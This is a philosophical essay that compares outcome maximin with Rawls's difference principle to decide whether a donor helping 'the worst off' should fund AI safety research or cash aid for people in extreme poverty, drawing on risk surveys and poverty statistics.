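# Helping the worst off: the worst outcome or the worst-off person, in choosing between AI risk and global poverty

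## Two meanings of helping the worst off

"Help the worst off" is a widely held ethical rule for setting priorities when money is limited. It can mean making the worst possible outcome as good as it can be, or making the worst-off person as well off as possible. Philosophers and economists have called both ideas "maximin" (short for maximising the minimum), which makes them easier to confuse. People using either meaning usually cite the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made the idea famous.

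A donor has $10,000 to give to one of two charities. One funds research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, in the hope of making it less likely that AI kills everyone. The other gives cash to some of the poorest households in the world. The donor wants to help the worst off, but that doesn't settle which charity to choose, because "worst" can describe a future or a person's situation. If it describes a future, the worst one is presumably the one with nobody left in it, and the money goes to AI safety. If it describes a person's situation, the worst-off person is presumably somebody living on a dollar or two a day, and the money goes to the cash charity.

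### Choosing when the outcome is uncertain

The reading about outcomes comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose without knowing what will happen. A decision problem has options, the things the chooser can do, and states of the world (outcomes), each a complete way things may turn out, such as "humanity survives" or "AI kills everyone". It usually also has probabilities, which measure how likely each state is.

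A small example shows the method. A farmer can plant a field in one of three ways, and the harvest, in sacks of grain, depends on the rain.

| Option | Dry year | Wet year | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorghum | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Half sorghum, half maize | 25 | 85 | 25 |
| Maize | 10 | 120 | 10 |

The maximin rule, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom words it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), is "Choose the action that has the best worst-case outcome". A farmer who follows the rule plants sorghum, because its 40 is the highest number in the last column.

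The maximin rule ignores probabilities. If one year in five is dry, maize yields 98 sacks on average (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 120), the mixed field 73 and sorghum 48, so a farmer who wants the highest expected value (the average weighted by probability) plants maize. The maximin farmer would plant sorghum even if only one year in a thousand were dry, giving up 70 sacks in every wet year. That looks foolish for a farmer with savings, but much less so for one whose children would starve on 10 sacks.

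Outcome maximin applies the same rule to the whole world instead of the field. The person choosing judges each state of the world as a whole, finds the worst state each option might lead to, and takes the option whose worst state is least bad. This rule could guide moral priorities, but not everyone who worries about extinction accepts it. Bostrom thinks preventing extinction should come before almost anything else, yet he rejects maximin.

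### What Rawls adds

Rawls wanted to know which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. He called this imagined choice the original position. The parties to it know general facts about economics and psychology, but a "veil of ignorance" hides from them their own class, sex, race, talents, religion and plans. They cannot rig the rules in their own favour because they do not know which rules would favour them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that they choose on rational grounds alone, not out of a feeling for fairness. The veil is what makes their choice fair. It also makes the original position a choice under uncertainty, which is how the maximin rule comes into Rawls's theory.

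People who do not know their own aims can still ask for things that are useful whatever those aims turn out to be. Rawls called these primary goods: liberties, opportunities, powers and positions of office, income and wealth, and the social conditions that let people respect themselves. He also used them to measure advantage, so a cheerful person with a small share of them counts as badly off and a miserable millionaire does not. Amartya Sen and other critics object that the same income does much less for a person with a serious disability. Rawls agreed that it would be unfair to use the same index for people with and without serious disabilities, and left the needs of those with serious disabilities to other principles.

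The difference principle, Rawls's rule for the economic part of the list, requires that social and economic inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. To follow it, a society would compare the economic systems it could have and adopt the one in which the lowest class does best, so long as everyone keeps equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. On these terms, even large inequalities are acceptable, but only if the people at the bottom could not do better under another arrangement.

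The farmer's table can also illustrate this if its rows are three economic systems and its columns are two classes of people. The first system gives the lower class 40 and the upper class 50, the second gives them 25 and 85, and the third gives them 10 and 120. The difference principle favours the first system, by the same arithmetic that led to sorghum. But only one kind of year will come, whereas both classes exist at once. The same farmer who gives up a larger harvest in a good year benefits from the insurance against a bad one. In the economy, richer people get 50 instead of 120 so that other people can get 40 instead of 10. Planting sorghum is therefore a matter of prudence, while choosing the more equal economy is a judgement about what people owe to one another.

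The maximin rule and the difference principle both protect a minimum, but the rule does not by itself prove the principle. Rawls may have given the impression that it did in 1971, but he later denied this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maximin is a sensible rule in the original position only if every alternative but one might leave a person in a position they could not accept. But a person could accept the worst position in a society that protects liberties, guarantees a decent minimum income, and otherwise aims for the highest average welfare. The maximin rule therefore gives the parties no reason to reject such a society in favor of the difference principle. Rawls's main argument against it instead appeals to reciprocity, the idea that the better off should not gain at the expense of the worse off. A donor can therefore accept the difference principle while thinking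 maximin a bad rule for choosing under uncertainty, or the reverse.

Rawls meant the difference principle for a society's economic institutions, not as advice to donors. His least advantaged are a class, not the single poorest individual. In *A Theory of Justice* he offered two ways to identify them, by the income and wealth of unskilled workers or by an income of half the median. He later added that he had in mind people who take a full part in the society's economic life. Using the principle to choose between charities across the whole world therefore extends it.

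### The two causes

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI systems cause everyone's death. The most common fear is that companies will build systems that are more capable than people at nearly everything and pursue goals nobody meant them to have, and that people will be unable to stop them. Another is that somebody will use AI to make a weapon that could kill everyone, such as an engineered virus. In what follows, an AI catastrophe is an event in which AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. This is narrower than Bostrom's term "existential risk", which also covers futures where humanity survives but permanently loses the chance of anything better.

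Every figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe is somebody's judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if it progresses so rapidly that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

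The institute asked about an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, so these figures cover more than extinction. An AI that killed one billion of the world's eight billion people would count. Someone who gives this event a 10% chance can't consistently give more than 10% to everyone dying in that time. So 2% to 10% is best read as a rough ceiling on the median expert's probability of extinction, leaving aside extinction that takes longer than five years.

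An older survey did ask about extinction, but combined it with another outcome in the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, for AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A mean three times the median indicates that a minority gave very high estimates. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of an event at Harvard put nearly the same question to their audience before the event began, the median answer was about 50%. That audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk and is a poor guide to what experts think, but the gap between 5% and 50% is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one of these numbers.

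Poverty is much easier to count. The World Bank defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3.00 per person per day at 2021 purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices so that $3.00 represents roughly what it would have bought in the United States in 2021. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the number of people below the line in 2026 at 811 million, or about one person in ten. This is a "nowcast", an estimate for a year whose household surveys are not yet in. For 2024, the latest year with enough survey data, the World Bank (2026) gave 824 million in its September update. The share of people in extreme poverty has hardly changed since 2019, and the Bank projects that the number will be higher in 2030 than it is now unless incomes grow faster.

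Most of these people live well below the poverty line. Their average consumption is $1.95 a day, compared with $22 for the average person worldwide, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. Both figures are in the same price-adjusted dollars as the poverty line, and an ordinary dollar usually buys more in a poor country than in the United States. If all of the donor's $10,000 reached one such person, it would therefore double what they live on for well over ten years. No one can say as definitely how $10,000 would change the chance of an AI catastrophe.

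### Two simple arguments

With these pieces in place it is possible to write out the reasoning behind each cheque. The argument for AI safety starts from outcomes:

1. To help the worst off is to make the worst possible state of the world as good as it can be.
2. The worst possible state of the world is one in which humanity goes extinct.
3. Making extinction less likely is a way of making the worst possible state as good as it can be.
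4. AI is a leading threat of extinction, and money spent on AI safety makes extinction less likely.
5. So a donor who wants to help the worst off should give to AI safety.

The same 2026 survey gives some support to premise 4. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and about 30% if it progresses slowly. (Here too, a global catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity.) Premise 3 is the doubtful one, because making extinction less likely doesn't make it any less bad if it happens, and the maximin rule ignores how likely outcomes are.

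The argument for aid starts from people:

1. To help the worst off is to make the worst-off person as well off as they can be.
2. The worst-off people are those in extreme poverty.
3. Of the things a donor could pay for, aid to people in extreme poverty does the most for them.
4. So a donor who wants to help the worst off should give to aid.

Premise 2 is the doubtful one here. The World Bank's line measures what people consume in a day, which is only one part of how their lives go. A child who dies at three in a comfortable home was never poor, but it is hard to say confidently that this child had a better life than a poor farmer who lives to seventy. If the length of a life counts, then the argument for aid has to take into account an event that would end billions of lives early.

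### The questions in order

A donor who wants to use the phrase "helping the worst off" to make a decision has five questions to answer. They are best answered in this order, because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. For instance, a donor who decides that "worst" describes outcomes does not need to identify the worst-off person.

1. **Which reading?** The donor must decide whether the standard is about the worst outcome or the worst-off person. Anyone who appeals to Rawls here should know that he wrote about the difference between the two maximins himself.
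2. **Who is worst off?** It might be the person with the least money today, or the person whose whole life goes worst, its length included.
3. **How does risk enter?** Each person faces several possible futures. The donor can work out every person's expected level and then look for the lowest (ex ante maximin), or find the lowest level in each state and then take the expected value of those (ex post maximin), and the results can differ.
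4. **Do deaths from AI change the result?** An AI catastrophe would kill the poor along with everyone else, so work on AI safety might turn out to be a way of helping the worst-off person after all.
5. **Who counts?** If humanity survives, a great many people will be born who would otherwise never exist. The donor must decide whether they are among those who can be worst off, or whether only people who will exist either way have a claim.

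## Which reading Rawls intended

Rawls meant the worst-off person, and he tried to stop people from confusing his principle with the maximin rule. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he wrote that economists may want to call the difference principle "the maximin criterion", but that he had "carefully avoided this name". The name already referred to a rule for choosing under great uncertainty, and he did not want to use it for two such different things. The maximin rule can apply to any choice, including a farmer's choice of crop, while the difference principle applies mainly to what Rawls called the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social institutions.

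Rawls also worried that the name might lead readers to think the main argument for the principle depends on people being extremely afraid of risk. He denied assuming this, and added that many of the reasons for the principle have nothing to do with risk.

Rawls made the same distinction for economists in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), published in the *American Economic Review*. He wrote that the principle for judging distributions and the rule for choosing under uncertainty "are two very different things", and he promised reasons for the principle that would not depend on the rule. Unfortunately, he also called the principle "the maximin equity criterion" and put "maximin" in the title, which made the two easier to confuse.

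Rawls gave the maximin rule very little backing, though a donor who favours AI safety might reply that he used it in his argument. He wrote that the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty", and he allowed it only under special conditions.

### How the rule seems to produce the principle

The confusion comes largely from section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls explains why people in the original position would choose his two principles of justice. The first guarantees equal basic liberties, and the second requires fair equality of opportunity and contains the difference principle. Rawls suggests thinking of them as "the maximin solution to the problem of social justice".

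The three economies from the farmer's table (40 for the lower class and 50 for the upper, 25 and 85, or 10 and 120) show what Rawls had in mind. For someone in the original position, being in the lower or upper class is a possible outcome, as a dry or wet year is for the farmer. Rawls says his principles are the ones a person would choose for a society in which "his enemy is to assign him his place". An enemy would always put the chooser in the lower class, so the chooser takes the first economy, which the difference principle also recommends. The difference principle therefore seems to follow from a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

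A chooser who is less averse to risk gets a different answer. If the classes are the same size and the chooser assumes an equal chance of landing in either, the expected levels are 45, 55 and 65, so the chooser picks the third economy. Reasoning like this leads to the principle of average utility, defended by the economist John Harsanyi, under which a society should make average well-being as high as possible. Rawls's position looks like the same calculation done by someone more averse to risk. Rawls strengthened that impression by remarking that if the parties are averse enough to risk, the principle of average utility will lead to nearly the same choices as the difference principle.

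Economists still read him this way. Mongin and Pivato (2021) write in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation* that Rawls defends the difference principle both directly, on moral grounds, and indirectly, through the better-known argument from the original position. They say the indirect argument deduces maximin as a social criterion from maximin as a criterion of rational choice. They recall how much this surprised economists in the 1970s, who were used to adding up everybody's advantages and had recently absorbed the case for maximising expected utility. Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow were among the critics, while Amartya Sen and Edmund Phelps were more sympathetic.

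This reading fits badly with the way section 26 begins. Rawls first imagines the parties starting from an equal division of income and wealth. They then ask whether to allow inequalities that would make everyone better off, and they have no reason to refuse. But because they started from equality, the people who would gain least have what Rawls calls a veto. Anyone who gets more must be able to justify it to those who get least, and this leads to the difference principle without anyone gambling. He introduces the maximin rule afterwards, as a "heuristic device", and says he discusses it only "to clarify the structure of the choice problem".

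Even if the economists are right that the principle depends on the rule, Rawls would not have endorsed outcome maximin, because the outcomes his parties compare are places in a society. The worst of these is a place at the bottom of a badly arranged economy, which is a fact about one person's life. Mongin and Pivato point out that Rawls and his critics considered only uncertainty about which member of society a person will turn out to be. They overlooked uncertainty about what will happen to the society itself, such as whether it will have a recession. Uncertainty about whether AI will kill everyone is of this second kind. A donor would therefore have to add to Rawls's theory to apply it to the worst possible future.

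### When the maximin rule makes sense

Rawls took his conditions for using the maximin rule from the economist William Fellner. There are three:

1. The chooser has no reliable way of judging how likely the various outcomes are.
2. The chooser cares very little about gaining anything above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

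Each condition justifies a feature of the rule that would otherwise be a fault. Ignoring probabilities is sensible if none can be trusted. Ignoring the best outcomes is sensible if the guaranteed outcome is already good enough. Giving up a likely gain to avoid an unlikely loss is sensible if the loss would be unbearable. Rawls thought the case for the rule was strongest when all three conditions held.

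He also gave an example of how silly the rule can be without them. One option gives either 0 or *n*, and the other gives either 1/*n* or 1, where *n* is any whole number.

| Option | If things go badly | If things go well |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | *n* |
| Second | 1/*n* | 1 |

If *n* is 2, the maximin rule picks the second option, which pays a half or 1, over the first, which pays 0 or 2, and a cautious person might agree. If *n* is a million, the rule still picks the second option, so the chooser gives up a possible million to guarantee a millionth. Rawls says that following the rule becomes irrational at some point as *n* grows. A millionth is hardly a satisfactory minimum or a disaster to lose.

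Rawls thought the original position met the conditions when the parties were comparing his two principles with average utility. The veil of ignorance hides the probabilities. The two principles guarantee equal liberties and a satisfactory minimum, which the parties would not want to risk for a larger income. Average utility might sometimes justify serfdom, or at least serious restrictions on some people's freedom, if others gained enough from it. In later work he put little weight on the missing probabilities, because he thought the argument could rest on how satisfactory the minimum was and how intolerable the alternatives might be.

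This is a good argument for protecting basic liberties. It doesn't show that the poorest class must be as rich as possible.

### A society with a guaranteed minimum

The difficulty appears when comparing the difference principle with a more moderate rival that protects liberties and guarantees a decent minimum before maximizing average utility. Rawls called such theories mixed conceptions. The minimum might be whatever meets people's basic needs, or a fixed fraction of the median income, such as a third.

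Suppose that all three economies in the example protect the basic liberties, and that a decent life takes 20. The third economy fails to provide one for everyone, because its lower class gets only 10. The first (40 and 50) and the second (25 and 85) both give everyone a decent life. The maximin rule still picks the first, since 40 is more than 25, but the chooser no longer has a good reason to use the rule, because nothing intolerable can happen in either economy. Choosing the second means risking a loss of 15 for a chance to gain 35, and a sensible person might well take that bet.

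Rawls accepted this. In a 2001 restatement of his theory, he said his own exposition was partly to blame for the widespread belief that the difference principle rests on the maximin rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had already conceded in 1971 that mixed conceptions are "much more difficult to argue against" than plain utilitarianism, because they do not threaten anyone's liberty.

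### Why reciprocity carries the argument

Rawls's argument instead concerns whether one class gains at another's expense. Suppose that an equal division would give each class 30. Moving to 40 for the lower class and 50 for the upper helps both, perhaps because higher pay leads some people to train for difficult jobs and everyone benefits from their work. The lower class therefore has no reason to object. Moving from there to 25 and 85 raises the average from 45 to 55, but the upper class gains 35 while the lower class loses 15. The difference principle selects 40 and 50, the last point at which the better off are not gaining at the expense of the worse off. A mixed conception that maximises the average subject to a guaranteed minimum selects 25 and 85, since 25 is above that minimum.

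Most people can see the appeal of stopping there, but it is harder to see why the parties in the original position would insist on it, since they are not choosing out of fairness. A party might say that 25 is enough to live on and 85 would be very good.

His answer is that the parties must make an agreement people can keep once the veil lifts and they learn which class they are in. Rawls thought the lower class would find a mixed conception hard to accept wholeheartedly. Though they would not starve or revolt, they would know that society had made them poorer than necessary so that others could be richer, and he expected many of them to lose self-respect, resent their position and withdraw from public life. Since the parties have an interest in self-respect and in a stable society, they should prefer the difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this Rawls's conjecture. It is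 partly a psychological prediction, and a society with a generous minimum might avoid the problem, so his case against mixed conceptions is weaker than his case against unrestricted utilitarianism.

Someone in the lower class who has 25 can complain to someone in the upper class who has 85, "You have that much only because I have less than I could have had." Both people exist and live under the same institutions. But if humanity survives, the survivors will not owe their good fortune to people in another future where everyone died, because that future will not have happened. So reciprocity gives a donor no reason to accept outcome maximin, even if the donor finds it completely convincing as an argument for the difference principle.

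### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls's principle is popular with the public, at least when survey questions resemble his thought experiment. Forse and Tronca (2018), in *The French and the Italians in relation to the difference principle*, compared a French survey from 2009 with an Italian one from 2016. Both surveys gave representative quota samples three scenarios meant to place respondents behind a veil of ignorance. In both countries, far more people supported making the poorest as well off as possible than supported strong equality or the highest total or average wealth. This preference held across many social and ideological divisions.

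This result doesn't show why they chose it. Behind a veil, people who think the difference principle is fair will give the same answer as people who are simply afraid of ending up poor. To separate the two motives, a survey would also have to ask people to choose for others while knowing that they were safe. The result also doesn't show how the principle would compare with a high average and a guaranteed minimum, the alternative Rawls found hardest to answer.

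Respondents were much less decided on whether a society with more poor people who are somewhat richer is more just than one with fewer poor people who are poorer. Under maximin the first is more just, since only how well off the poorest are matters, not how many of them there are. Yet many people who had just favoured the poorest seem to have hesitated. A donor who also hesitates probably cares about how many people are affected as well as how well off the worst off are, and the number of people affected is a large part of the usual case for preventing extinction.

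### Would the parties worry about extinction?

Rawls never wrote about existential risk, but Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that his theory has implications for it. They define an existential catastrophe as one that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and exercise two capacities that Rawls thought essential to moral persons: a sense of justice, and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. Extinction would do this, and so would an inescapable worldwide tyranny.

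Porter and Gibbons begin with the veil of ignorance, behind which the parties don't know which generation they belong to. Rawls says the parties have to choose principles whose consequences they are prepared to live with "whatever generation they turn out to belong to", and he suggests requiring that they also want all earlier generations to have followed the same principles. Porter and Gibbons argue that no generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that endangered its existence, so the parties would be greatly concerned to reduce existential risk.

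They add a second argument for the same conclusion, one that doesn't depend on future generations. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, the parties might belong to a generation that faces such a risk, so they would not want principles that made it harder to reduce.

Porter and Gibbons want to change Rawls's insistence on democracy. Voters know little about complicated risks and have little incentive to think carefully about them, and elections reward politicians for results that come soon. Because nobody knows which political system is best at reducing existential risk, Porter and Gibbons think the parties have a significant, though not necessarily decisive, reason not to require equal political rights. Societies could then experiment with other systems, provided that these respected the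 rest of Rawls's principles. Porter and Gibbons admit that other systems might be worse. For somebody choosing between charities, the important part is the earlier claim that the parties would be greatly concerned about existential risk.

That claim is weak where it appeals to earlier generations. Rawls's parties all belong to one existing generation, whichever it is, so they can be sure that no earlier catastrophe prevented them from being born. Porter and Gibbons see the problem and reply that duties to later generations come from the idea of society as a fair scheme of cooperation over time, not from the claims of particular future people. This helps to explain why each generation should treat the next one fairly. It is less clear that it explains why there must be a next one, since people who cooperate can have duties to each other without having a duty to bring in anyone new.

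The argument from the parties' own generation avoids this difficulty, and I think it succeeds as far as it goes.

A tenth of Ord's figure is 1 in 60, and people who faced that chance of dying in a catastrophe would want their institutions to take it seriously. But they would fear losing their own lives, or living without any hope of freedom. Each party is protecting a person and does not have to rank whole states of the world. The argument also uses probabilities, which the maximin rule ignores.

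Being greatly concerned about existential risk also doesn't require putting it first. To show how much it matters, Porter and Gibbons cite a principle that Rawls was willing to place ahead of his other two, which requires a society to meet its citizens' basic needs so that they can understand and use their rights. A catastrophe would prevent that, but extreme poverty already does, for people whose needs are known rather than forecast. The principle gives both causes a strong claim but doesn't establish which is stronger.

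Rawls lets the parties know general facts only if these are well established and not controversial. Porter and Gibbons think that nuclear war, asteroid impacts and engineered pandemics pass this test, but they list AI with the wrong goals among the risks still in dispute. Their argument doesn't depend on AI risk, since the other dangers are enough to make the parties worry. But a donor to AI safety has to supply separate evidence that AI is dangerous and that the money would help.

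### From Rawls to a donor's decision

What the difference principle covers, what the parties would want and what a donor should do are separate questions. The principle does not cover extinction. It is a rule for arranging inequalities among a society's members, and if everyone dies there are no inequalities left to arrange and no least advantaged class to benefit. The parties would probably still want protection against extinction, for the same reason they would want protection against other threats to their lives and freedom. They could get it from other principles without changing the difference principle.

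Neither point determines where a donor should send $10,000. The difference principle applies to basic institutions, not gifts, and Rawls (1968), in *Distributive Justice*, gives a wealthy person dividing an estate as an example of a different kind of problem. He designed the principle for a single, more or less self-sufficient society and did not extend it across borders. Comparing AI safety with global poverty therefore uses only the form of his principle, the concern for whoever is worst off.

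Some of Rawls's reasons don't apply to international giving. Reciprocity holds between people who take part in the same system of cooperation. A donor in Toronto and a farmer in Malawi may be connected by trade and finance, but that alone doesn't show that the donor is better off at the farmer's expense. Many donors would say they help simply because the farmer's need is urgent and they can do something about it. That is a good reason to help, but it doesn't imply that the poorest person must always come first.

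Rawls's reply to a familiar objection doesn't apply to donors either. Critics objected that, under the difference principle, whether it is just to give a billion dollars to the better off could depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. Rawls answered that such cases would not arise in practice, because equal liberties, fair opportunities and open competition would keep the gains of different classes connected. A donor can't rely on that connection, because the same money might add a penny a day to the income of the poorest person alive, who lives somewhere very hard to reach, or double the incomes of several families who are only slightly less poor. A donor who would help the families is already giving the worst off less than absolute priority.

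## Whether choosing by the worst outcome favours preventing extinction

The maximin rule compares options strictly by their worst possible outcomes, so a donor who follows it has no reason to pay for a lower risk of extinction. If the rule favours either charity, it favours aid. The first simple argument reached the opposite conclusion because it relied on the premise that making extinction less likely improves the worst possible state of the world, which is false under maximin. Philosophers have tried to repair the rule by limiting it to special conditions, but a choice between charities doesn't meet them. A rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight supports AI safety better, but it keeps very little of maximin.

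### The exact rule

Outcome maximin needs only one number for each option. If V(a, s) is the value of the whole state s when a person chooses option a, the worst value of that option is

W(a) = the lowest V(a, s) among all states s that are possible under a

and the person should choose the option with the highest W(a). Probability matters only for deciding which states are possible. A state with one chance in a billion counts exactly as much as a state with nine chances in ten, and a state with no chance at all drops out.

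Suppose that a world in which humanity survives is worth 100, a world in which it soon goes extinct is worth 0, and the chance of extinction is 10%. Two large programmes cost the same. Safety research would cut the chance of extinction to 5%. Aid would not change that chance, but it would add 5 to the value of either world, because people's lives would improve at once, even if a catastrophe came later. The last row of the table is an imaginary programme that removes every risk of extinction.

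| Option | Chance of extinction | Value if extinct | Value if humanity survives | Worst value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Safety research | 5% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Aid | 10% | 5 | 105 | 5 | 95 |
| Perfect protection | 0% | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Safety research and aid are equally good on average. But the strict rule favours aid, because halving the risk leaves the worst value at 0, the same as doing nothing, while aid has a value of 5 in the extinction column. Any number above zero would give the same result. The rule would therefore rank one good meal for everybody before extinction above cutting the risk from 10% to one in a billion, which still leaves the worst value at 0. Removing the remaining one-in-a-billion risk would raise the worst value to 100.

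### Bostrom's objection

No option can remove every risk of extinction. Bostrom's example of a risk nobody can remove is a vacuum phase transition, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. One might have started in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and could arrive at any moment. Since extinction is a possible outcome of every option, the maximin rule amounts to doing whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is coming. Bostrom concludes that under this rule we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow", and he rejects the rule because this is implausible.

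For a donor with $10,000, the closest equivalent to a party is giving cash to poor households, who can spend it within weeks. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2023) reaches the same result in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, which compares health programmes with efforts to prevent nuclear war. She imagines the maximin reasoning as "If we might die in a nuclear war, at least we'll all be healthier!" Someone following maximin would prefer a health programme that helps in every state of the world, unless the effort to prevent war removed the risk completely.

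If extinction might come before the money arrives, neither donation does any good in the worst case, and the rule ranks them equally. Breaking the tie by the next-worst cases, in which the money arrives first, favours the cash again. But nobody who cares about poverty should welcome this argument for aid, because it also favours cash over a school, which takes years to benefit anyone, and would favour a party for the rich if they enjoyed it enough.

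One reply is that vacuum phase transitions are too far-fetched to count. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that supporters of precaution commonly require a threat to be at least minimally plausible, which one of them calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". This requirement excludes vacuum phase transitions but not nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and research on controlling AI would prevent neither. Even if AI were the only plausible threat, $10,000 could not remove it.

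Another difficulty is that the problem reappears at the cut-off. Suppose that threats with less than one chance in a million don't count. The rule then gives no credit for reducing the risk from 10% to two in a million, but full credit for reducing it from there to just under one in a million. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) objects to thresholds in precautionary principles generally because a tiny difference in the danger can produce a huge difference in policy.

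The donor who wrote the third premise probably had another rule in mind, Bostrom's maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In the table this rule favours safety research, which gives a 95% chance of survival, compared with 90% for aid. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and he bases it on the enormous number of lives the future could contain. A donor can find that reason convincing, but it is different from wanting to help the worst off.

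### A job in Chicago

The same problem arises in ordinary choices. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that starts the next day, so the New Yorker would have to fly there. Someone following maximin must stay in New York, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job, because dying in a plane crash is worse than having a bad job.

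If the New York job is worth 90, the Chicago job 100 and death 0, expected value favours Chicago as long as the chance of a crash is below 10%. Most people would get on the plane. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. He traces the fault to a lack of continuity. A danger should matter less as it becomes less likely, and hardly at all when it is extremely unlikely, but maximin gives it full weight at any probability above zero.

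Harsanyi's New Yorker and Bostrom's partygoers both follow maximin, but the New Yorker is too timid and the partygoers are reckless. They differ because Harsanyi assumes in passing that the New Yorker has no chance of soon dying from anything except a plane crash. Without that assumption, death is the worst outcome of both jobs, and maximin no longer gives any reason to avoid the plane. Maximin can therefore require every precaution or none, depending on whether a very small probability is treated as zero.

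### Limiting the rule to special conditions

Rawls could answer that he allowed the rule only under special conditions and never recommended it for planes or bridges. An encyclopedia entry, *Maximin Principle*, reports that his defenders also appeal to the stakes and finality of the choice behind the veil of ignorance. Extinction is about as final as an outcome can be, so a donor to AI safety might hope the same defence applies.

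The philosopher Stephen Gardiner developed this approach in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), using an example that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein repeats in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each outcome is, B looks like the sensible choice. Gardiner's principle is to take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. He thinks it suits climate change and genetically modified crops. *There is no core to precaution* disputes the whole approach, arguing that no single decision rule captures what people mean by precaution.

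In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off, but he thought it could make sense when regulators cannot assign probabilities at all. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

Rawls's first condition is that reliable probabilities are lacking. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and he doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. The wide gap between the AI researchers and the Harvard audience gives his doubt some support.

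Some economists, including Milton Friedman, deny that this kind of uncertainty exists. They think people's choices show what probabilities they assign, even if they can't state them. Sunstein replies that his Labradors' choices about cars and strangers don't show that the dogs know the odds. Economists also object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, likewise describes it as an extremely risk-averse or pessimistic standard. Sunstein thinks the objection about infinite aversion fails when there are no probabilities. This seems right, because a person can't be overreacting to a small probability if nobody knows that it is small.

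But Sunstein admits that complete uncertainty is "pretty rare", and that regulators can often at least say that a risk is between 1% and 5%. A range may be enough for a decision. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million is worth having if its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Few people who have thought about AI would put the chance of extinction at one in a billion, or at 99.9%. The first condition therefore holds only partly for the size of the risk. It holds better for how much $10,000 would reduce the risk, which is much harder to estimate.

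The case for AI safety is weakest on Rawls's second condition, which requires an option that guarantees an acceptable minimum. Extinction is certainly intolerable, which satisfies his third condition. But while a person in Gardiner's example can avoid being shot by choosing B, a donor can't ensure that extinction is avoided by giving to AI safety or to anyone else, so neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum.

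A government is in a better position because it could ban the most dangerous AI systems. Even then, the guarantee would require other governments to do the same, and it would cover only AI. If a worldwide ban worked perfectly, the question would be whether people could care very little about what they gave up. Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A patient who would have been saved by a medicine that AI discovered would die. New technology may also bring what he calls "miracles", very large benefits whose probability is as uncertain as that of the catastrophe.

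Supporters of a ban can adapt Gardiner's reply about climate change. He accepts that stabilising emissions would be expensive but thinks the world economy could manage the cost, especially compared with what climate change might do. People have likewise lived without advanced AI until now, and if the ban were temporary, many of the benefits would still come later. This is a reasonable argument for accepting a large loss to avoid a much larger one. But Rawls's condition is that the chooser cares hardly at all about the gains, and few people care so little about cures for cancer or faster growth in poor countries.

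Sunstein's older examples also suggest some caution. He says the cases for applying maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops now look badly out of date. Strict regulation of the crops might have deprived people in extreme poverty of cheap food.

A donor who gives money to reduce AI risk gives up the aid it could have provided, and that aid would help a very poor person too much to count as a gain that hardly matters. The donor doesn't give up AI's benefits, because the donation wouldn't ban anything.

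If all three conditions held completely, the decision would be easy without the rule. Sunstein notes that people who can avoid a possible catastrophe for $1 might as well pay it. Harsanyi similarly argued that maximin leads to sensible choices only when maximising expected utility would lead to about the same ones.

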